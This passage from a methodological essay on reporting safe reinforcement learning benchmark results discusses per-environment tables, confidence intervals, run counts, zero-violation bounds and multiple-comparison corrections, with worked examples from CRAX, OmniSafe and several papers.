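The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after the robot falls. To test whether the difference in episode endings explained the results, Voelcker and colleagues switched off early endings in the Gym version. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so early endings can't fully explain the results. If results on one version of Hopper don't carry over to another, it is hard to see what wider population of tasks a set of eight assorted ones could represent.

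The objection holds when there is a random sample from a defined population. If a simulator places hazards at random in every episode, for example, the layouts are a true sample, and the constraint requires averaging over them. The same would be true of 50 test sites that a company drew at random from all of its warehouses. Even then, the company would want to know how many sites exceeded the limit and what they had in common. P3O's seven failures in CRAX are all in the three Point tasks, and knowing this is more useful to someone with a new navigation task than knowing that P3O is safe in 71% of environments.

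### One ranking, long tables and selective quotation

Some readers do need a single ranking. A researcher starting on an unfamiliar task can sensibly begin with an algorithm that does well across many environments. Choosing one set of hyperparameters for a whole benchmark also requires combining results. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluates algorithms this way because tuning separately for each environment can overfit and make an algorithm look better than it is. It also points out that counting the environments an algorithm wins is an informal kind of aggregation, so a paper that prints a full table and then counts the bold entries is still combining results across environments.

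For most other purposes, a single ranking is less necessary than it seems. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) questions whether ranking algorithms in small simulated environments is clearly useful, and argues that such experiments mainly help researchers find problems with an algorithm. Summary scores are bad at revealing those problems. For example, FOCOPS barely moves the six-legged robot, which is probably the most useful thing its developers could learn from CRAX, but they could not learn it from the algorithm's average reward.

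Full tables can take up too much space in the main text, but they can go in an appendix, where Tomilin and colleagues put CRAX's table of 384 numbers. Larger benchmarks can publish their results online, as Omi and colleagues did with the scores and settings of every policy they trained. A more serious worry is that few people read appendices. A reader who sees only CRAX's summary will learn that P3O has the most wins, but not that one of them came with a reward of 0.1.

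The strongest objection to reporting results separately is that people can quote them selectively. With 24 separate results, the developer of any algorithm in CRAX could truthfully say that it came first in a standard safety benchmark, and so could someone promoting unconstrained PPO. The more results a paper reports, the more likely some differences are due to chance. A summary that the benchmark's designers fix in advance gives authors less freedom to choose what to quote, which is a good reason to print one next to the separate results.

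However, selective reporting is harder to detect when a paper gives only a summary. If an author quotes one favourable environment from a full table, readers can check the other rows, but they can't do this if the author leaves out the unfavourable environments and reports only an average of the rest. Omi and colleagues searched 8,000 random subsets of their datasets and found one in which ACT came first by a clear margin, one in which DT did and one in which BCQ did. These subsets contained 12, 10 and 12 datasets respectively, about as many as the tasks in the original DT paper, so none would look suspicious.

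## What a per-environment report contains and how much data it needs

A per-environment report should let readers check whether the algorithm met each cost limit and judge how much the results would change if someone trained it again. Mean reward and mean cost are not enough for that. The main difficulty is noise, because most experiments have only a few runs per environment.

### What to report

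For each environment, readers need:

- the cost limit, what a unit of cost means, and why the authors chose that limit
- the mean reward and mean cost of every run, and which policy from the run they describe
- a 95% interval for the mean reward and the mean cost over runs
- the share of runs whose mean cost exceeds the limit and, within each run, the share of episodes that exceed it
- the reward and cost of the run with the highest cost
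- the reward and cost of an algorithm trained without the constraint
- a file with the return, cost and length of every evaluation episode

Many papers since Safety Gym have used a cost limit of 25, often without explaining how much harm it allows. A limit in physical units is easier to interpret. Both of Yun and colleagues' tasks have such limits. In one, a simulated quadrotor must stay below 3 metres while following a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres. In the other, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swings out to 2.5 metres. Readers can tell from these figures how serious a violation is, and that an agent would exceed the limit if it ignored the constraint.

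Authors have to say which policy they evaluated because a training run produces many. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate the last one. Yun and colleagues use ten test episodes to choose one policy from each run, then evaluate it on 1,000. Both methods are reasonable, but their results aren't comparable because choosing a policy favours the better moments of a run. Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar difference in evaluation had reversed a ranking on Atari 100k. CURL's published score came from a procedure that favours high scores, which made CURL look better than DER. When they evaluated DER with the same procedure, DER scored far above CURL.

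The last policy can also perform unusually well or badly by chance. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) tracked the returns of deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each action. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, the return of a typical run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the variant and the task. Averaging results over several late checkpoints reduces this noise, but the average does not describe any single deployable policy.

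The highest cost among 20 runs tends to be higher than the highest among three, so the report has to give the number of runs next to the highest cost. The file of episodes is small, since all three levels of CRAX would fill 245,760 rows, or about 12 megabytes at 50 characters a row. The file should include episode lengths, because early falls can make costs look low.

### Two charts for each environment

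The first chart plots each run as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks the cost limit, and a cross marks the unconstrained algorithm. Good runs are high and to the left of the line. Because the chart shows each run's reward and cost together, it is easy to spot runs where the cost is low because the agent did very little.

Low costs of this kind occur in practice. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* adds signals from an image model to PPO-Lagrangian. In the paper's hardest driving setting, this reduced the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% under plain PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4%, but it also raised the share with no cost and hardly any return from 5.2% to 28.6%. The paper concludes that the improvement may come partly from less active policies.

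Each point in the chart is an estimate. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of a run's mean is 2.7 with 128 episodes and 6.7 with 20, so points close to the line could be on the wrong side of it.

The second chart shows the spread over episodes as a cumulative curve. Its height at each cost x is the share of episodes with a cost of at most x. At the cost limit, the height is therefore the share of episodes that comply, and the gap to 100% is the violation rate. Since costs can't be negative, the area between the curve and the 100% line equals the mean cost. The volatile policy from earlier has a cost of 400 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest, so its curve starts at 95% and stays flat until 400. The steady policy's curve stays at zero until 20 and then jumps to 100%. The area between the curve and the 100% line is 20 for both policies.

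Each run should have its own curve, because a single pooled curve can't distinguish the earlier set of 20 volatile policies from the set with 19 safe policies and one failure. With separate curves, the first set would appear as 20 identical curves, and the second would have one curve far from the rest.

More episodes make the shape of a curve more reliable. With 20 episodes, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the whole measured curve is within about 30 percentage points of the true one. The margin falls to 12 points with 128 episodes and 4 points with 1,000.

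Agents that keep adapting to a new task from one episode to the next need a third chart, which shows cost by episode number. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* studies such agents and requires their expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode. One of its methods penalises costly actions more strongly only after an episode has gone over budget. An average over a whole deployment could hide costs above the budget in the first few episodes.

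### The 20 invented runs, reported this way

The box plot example used 20 costs from 2 to 40, four environments and a limit of 25. Here are algorithm B's runs again, with invented rewards and an unconstrained algorithm for reference:

| Environment | Unconstrained reward and cost | B: reward of each run, with its cost in brackets | Mean cost (95% interval) | Runs over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 12 | 18 (2), 19 (4), 18 (6), 20 (8), 19 (10) | 6 (2.1 to 9.9) | 0 of 5 |
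| 2 | 20, 90 | 1 (12), 2 (14), 1 (16), 2 (18), 1 (20) | 16 (12.1 to 19.9) | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 20, 60 | 12 (22), 13 (24), 14 (26), 15 (28), 16 (30) | 26 (22.1 to 29.9) | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 20, 120 | 17 (32), 16 (34), 15 (36), 14 (38), 13 (40) | 36 (32.1 to 39.9) | 5 of 5 |

Both B and the unconstrained algorithm meet the limit in Environment 1, so B's result there is no evidence that it responds to cost. In Environment 2, B meets the limit by hardly doing the task. In Environment 3, the runs with higher rewards are the ones that break the limit, and the interval includes 25, so five runs are too few to tell whether B's mean cost is acceptable. In Environment 4, B clearly fails. A pooled report would give a mean cost of 21 and a mean reward of 12.3, which looks like moderate success within the limit.

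Algorithm A had the same 20 costs, but they varied widely within each environment. Its mean cost was 24 in Environment 4, with an interval from 8.3 to 39.7, and the intervals in the other three environments also included 25. A counts as safe in all four under CRAX's rule, but five runs are too few to confirm that in any of them. Anyone who picks a low-cost policy from A's runs should test it on new episodes, because the lowest measured cost is probably partly due to luck.

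### Three published examples

| | OmniSafe | Yun and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 14 | 2 | 26 |
| Runs per algorithm | Not stated in the table | 10 | 3 |
| Episodes per run | Not stated in the table | 1,000 | 20 |
| Measure of spread | Standard deviation | Interval over runs, standard deviation | Standard deviation over runs |
| Worst result | No | Worst run and largest violation | No |
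| Reference that ignores the limit | Four algorithms | None, but both tasks lead out of the safe region | Behaviour cloning |

OmniSafe's benchmark page *On-Policy Algorithms* gives the mean reward and mean cost of 20 algorithms in each environment at a cost limit of 25. It also provides training curves, settings, scripts and raw data, which covers most of the list above.

Readers can't tell from the table what its standard deviations measure. In CarGoal1, FOCOPS has a mean cost of 31.66 with a standard deviation of 93.51. Since costs can't be negative, the mean of their squares is at most the largest cost times the mean cost. The mean of the squares also equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the largest cost was at least about 308, or 12 times the limit. The page's example script trains each algorithm with five seeds, and the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can't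 exceed about 2.2 times their mean. Here it is almost three times the mean. If the navigation results also used five seeds, the spread must include differences between episodes. The table doesn't show whether FOCOPS had one bad policy or several policies with rare bad episodes.

Yun and colleagues distinguish these cases better. They count an episode as safe only if it never breaks the constraint, and they report both the overall share of safe episodes and the share in the worst run:

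| Task and algorithm | Safe episodes, all runs | Safe episodes, worst run | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
| Quadrotor, SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| Quadrotor, CPO | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| Quadrotor, SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |

MPS (model predictive shielding) switches to a recovery policy when the planned action might leave no safe way back. All ten of its runs have violations in a small share of episodes, so retraining would probably not help. With SAC-Lagrangian on the quadrotor, at least one run was unsafe in every episode. But the interval for its interquartile mean extends to 100%, which is possible only if at least one other run was safe in nearly every episode. A user could therefore train several policies and keep a good one. The last column shows the size of the violations. SAC with a high penalty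 exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres.

The tables would be even better if they listed all ten safety rates for each algorithm. For CPO, readers know that the worst run was never safe and that the average safety rate was 70%, but they can't tell whether one run failed or three.

Keswani and colleagues report that their offline method, FOCAL, meets the cost limit in all 26 tasks, judged by the mean over three runs. In CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost is 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10. The largest possible standard deviation for three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.65 is about 1.13, and it is close to that only if two are near zero and one is large. Solving for the values shows that one of the three policies had a mean cost of about 1.9 times the limit, or about 19 with a limit of 10, although the table marks the task as safe.

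LSPC's result in SwimmerVelocity, 0.62 with a standard deviation of 1.07, has the same pattern. But this reconstruction relies on the caption's statement that the deviations are taken over three runs, which can't be true of every entry. In DroneRun, CDT has a mean cost of 0.30 with a deviation of 0.68, but three runs with that mean allow a deviation of at most 0.52. Printing the three costs would take about as much space as a mean and a deviation, and readers wouldn't have to reconstruct them.

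### How many runs are enough

Results for a single task are noisy when they come from few episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, runs ten episodes per task and therefore reports only aggregate results. It calculates that a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after ten episodes. For conclusions about individual tasks, it recommends at least 100 episodes, which narrows the margin to about 10 points.

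Training runs are noisy too, and they cost much more than episodes. Tomilin and colleagues measured this noise by training every algorithm 20 times in all eight Level 1 environments. For each number of runs, they computed the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the eight algorithms and over reward and cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for such an interval, mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n runs and t is a multiplier that shrinks as n grows. The last column shows what this formula gives:

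| Runs | Half-width in CRAX | Half-width by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% of the mean | 9.0 s |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 22% | 1.2 s |
| 10 | About 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest | 0.7 s |
| 20 | Still about 30% on the hardest | 0.5 s |

Much of the early improvement probably comes from the multiplier, which falls from 12.7 at two runs to 4.3 at three and 2.8 at five. It is so large at two runs because two runs give a very poor estimate of the spread, and the true spread could be much larger.

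If the spread stayed the same, the interval at 20 runs would be about a third narrower than at ten. On the hardest tasks, it barely narrowed. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals there to occasional runs that fail to learn anything useful. A larger sample is more likely to include such runs, which increase the spread.

Three runs can also give a misleadingly narrow interval if their results happen to be similar. In Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three runs than at 20 because the first three were similar by chance. If one training run in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and readers won't be able to tell from the interval that some runs fail. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

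These percentages mix cost with reward, so they don't directly give the precision of cost. They also exaggerate the uncertainty where the mean is close to zero, which may contribute to the 382% that Spider Lift reaches at two runs. If they did apply to an algorithm with a mean cost of 24, a half-width of 22% would give an interval from 18.7 to 29.3. A half-width of 5% would give 22.8 to 25.2, which still includes the limit. Many constrained algorithms push their mean cost towards the limit, so extra runs often won't show which side of the limit the mean is on. Reporting "24, between 19 and 29" is therefore more useful than reporting "safe", and it also shows that a large excess is unlikely.

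Comparing two algorithms takes more runs than many papers have. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, works out how many runs each of two configurations needs for a given difference to be detectable. With a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs, a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs each, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. The figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detection:

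n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Ten runs can reliably detect only differences of at least 1.25 standard deviations, and three runs only differences of at least 2.3.

Whether more runs are practical depends on the simulator. The full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. Ten more runs per algorithm at Level 1 would add a third to the total, or about five days on CRAX and nearly four months on Safety-Gymnasium.

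### What zero violations prove

If a policy breaks the limit in a share p of its episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible, the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
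| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

FOCAL had no cost in AntVelocity, but each run had only 20 episodes, so each of its policies could still break the limit in about one episode in seven. The episodes also have to be new, because authors can't count the episodes they used to choose a policy as evidence of how well it does.

The bound also helps to check the mean cost. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs one unit, no episode can cost more than 1,000. After 20 episodes with no cost, the expected cost could still be as high as 139. After 128 such episodes, it is at most about 23, which is low enough to show that the policy meets a limit of 25.

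The discussion so far concerns one trained policy. The same formula applies to the training method, with runs as the samples. If none of ten runs produces an unsafe policy, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 26%. With three runs, it could be as high as 63%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 runs, which is enough for a useful estimate. When all 50 succeed, it puts the probability that a new run will succeed between 92.9% and 100%.

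In the vehicle task of Yun and colleagues, SAC with a high penalty had no violations in 10,000 episodes. This is strong evidence about the ten policies, since the upper bound on each one's violation rate is 0.3%, but much weaker evidence about the training method, because there were only ten runs. Yun and colleagues' own method, PS2-RL, also had no violations, but the case for its safety rests on a proof rather than on these counts. The proof shows that correcting each action so that a safe recovery remains possible, as PS2-RL does, keeps the system safe under stated assumptions.

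### More episodes or more runs

Extra episodes are cheap, but they reduce only part of the noise. With R runs of E episodes each, the standard error of the mean cost is:

√(σ_run²/R + σ_episode²/(R × E))

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of one policy's episodic costs. With values of 4 and 30, as in the earlier example:

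| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 1,280 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.9 |

With three runs, no number of episodes can bring the standard error below 2.3. Ten runs of 128 episodes give a lower standard error than three runs of 1,000, with fewer than half as many episodes in total.

Treating all episodes as independent makes results look more precise than they are. In the driving experiment from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, each method had ten runs of 50 episodes. If the 500 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the 12.2-point reduction in very costly episodes would run from about 7 to 18 points. Resampling whole runs, as the paper does, gives an interval from 3.2 to 21.8 points. When the same configuration was trained a second time, the two sets of runs differed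 by 8.2 points. The paper therefore treats the direction of the improvement as detectable but its size as imprecise.

### Handling many comparisons

A report that makes more comparisons is more likely to show a striking difference by chance. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs, so comparing the reward of every pair in each of CRAX's 24 environments takes 672 tests. If no two algorithms truly differed, about 34 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

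*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 24 tests, each p-value must be below about 0.2%. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. In the usual procedure, researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/m, and report every difference up to that point. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported differences are false. This suits comparisons across many environments where two algorithms might differ.

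A claim that an algorithm meets the cost limit in all 24 environments needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the whole 95% interval must lie below the limit in each. If the claim is false, the algorithm's true mean cost exceeds the limit in at least one environment. It has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing everywhere is also at most 5%. A claim that the algorithm fails in at least one environment does need a correction. If its true mean cost is exactly at the limit in all 24 environments, testing each at the 5% level gives about a 71% chance of finding a violation in at least one.

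Correcting for this would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide real violations, which usually matter more for safety. It is better to leave the cost intervals uncorrected and run more seeds in the environments where cost seems to exceed the limit. Authors can reserve corrections for claims about which algorithm is better, and choose the most important comparisons before they see the results.

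Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because they reduce results to "significant" or "not significant", and readers often misinterpret both. They prefer intervals and the sizes of differences. However, two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. If two independent mean costs are 10 ± 3 and 15 ± 3, the intervals overlap from 12 to 13, but the difference is 5 ± 4.2, which excludes zero. Papers that compare two algorithms should therefore give an interval for the difference.

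### Fitting dozens of environments into a paper

The main text of a paper with 24 environments and eight algorithms has no room for 48 detailed charts, but it can include a one-page grid with a row for each algorithm and a labeled column for each environment. Each of the 192 cells gives the number of runs within the cost limit, such as 7/10, and is shaded by mean reward as a fraction of the unconstrained algorithm's. A paper that compares a new algorithm with only two others could instead fit all 24 charts of reward against cost on one page, with 30 points in each if every algorithm has ten runs.

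The main text also has room for both detailed charts in two or three environments. Authors should choose these environments by a rule, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones. For example, they could show the environment where their algorithm has the highest cost relative to the limit and the one where its relative cost is closest to the median. If the paper also gives a summary over all environments, the text next to it should name those where the algorithm exceeded the cost limit.

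The appendix can hold both charts for every environment and a table of every run's reward and cost. At Level 1 of CRAX, that table would have 640 rows. The results of individual episodes belong in an online file.

The grid works for small experiments too, as long as it shows counts instead of verdicts. FOCAL's cell for CarGoal2 would read 2/3.
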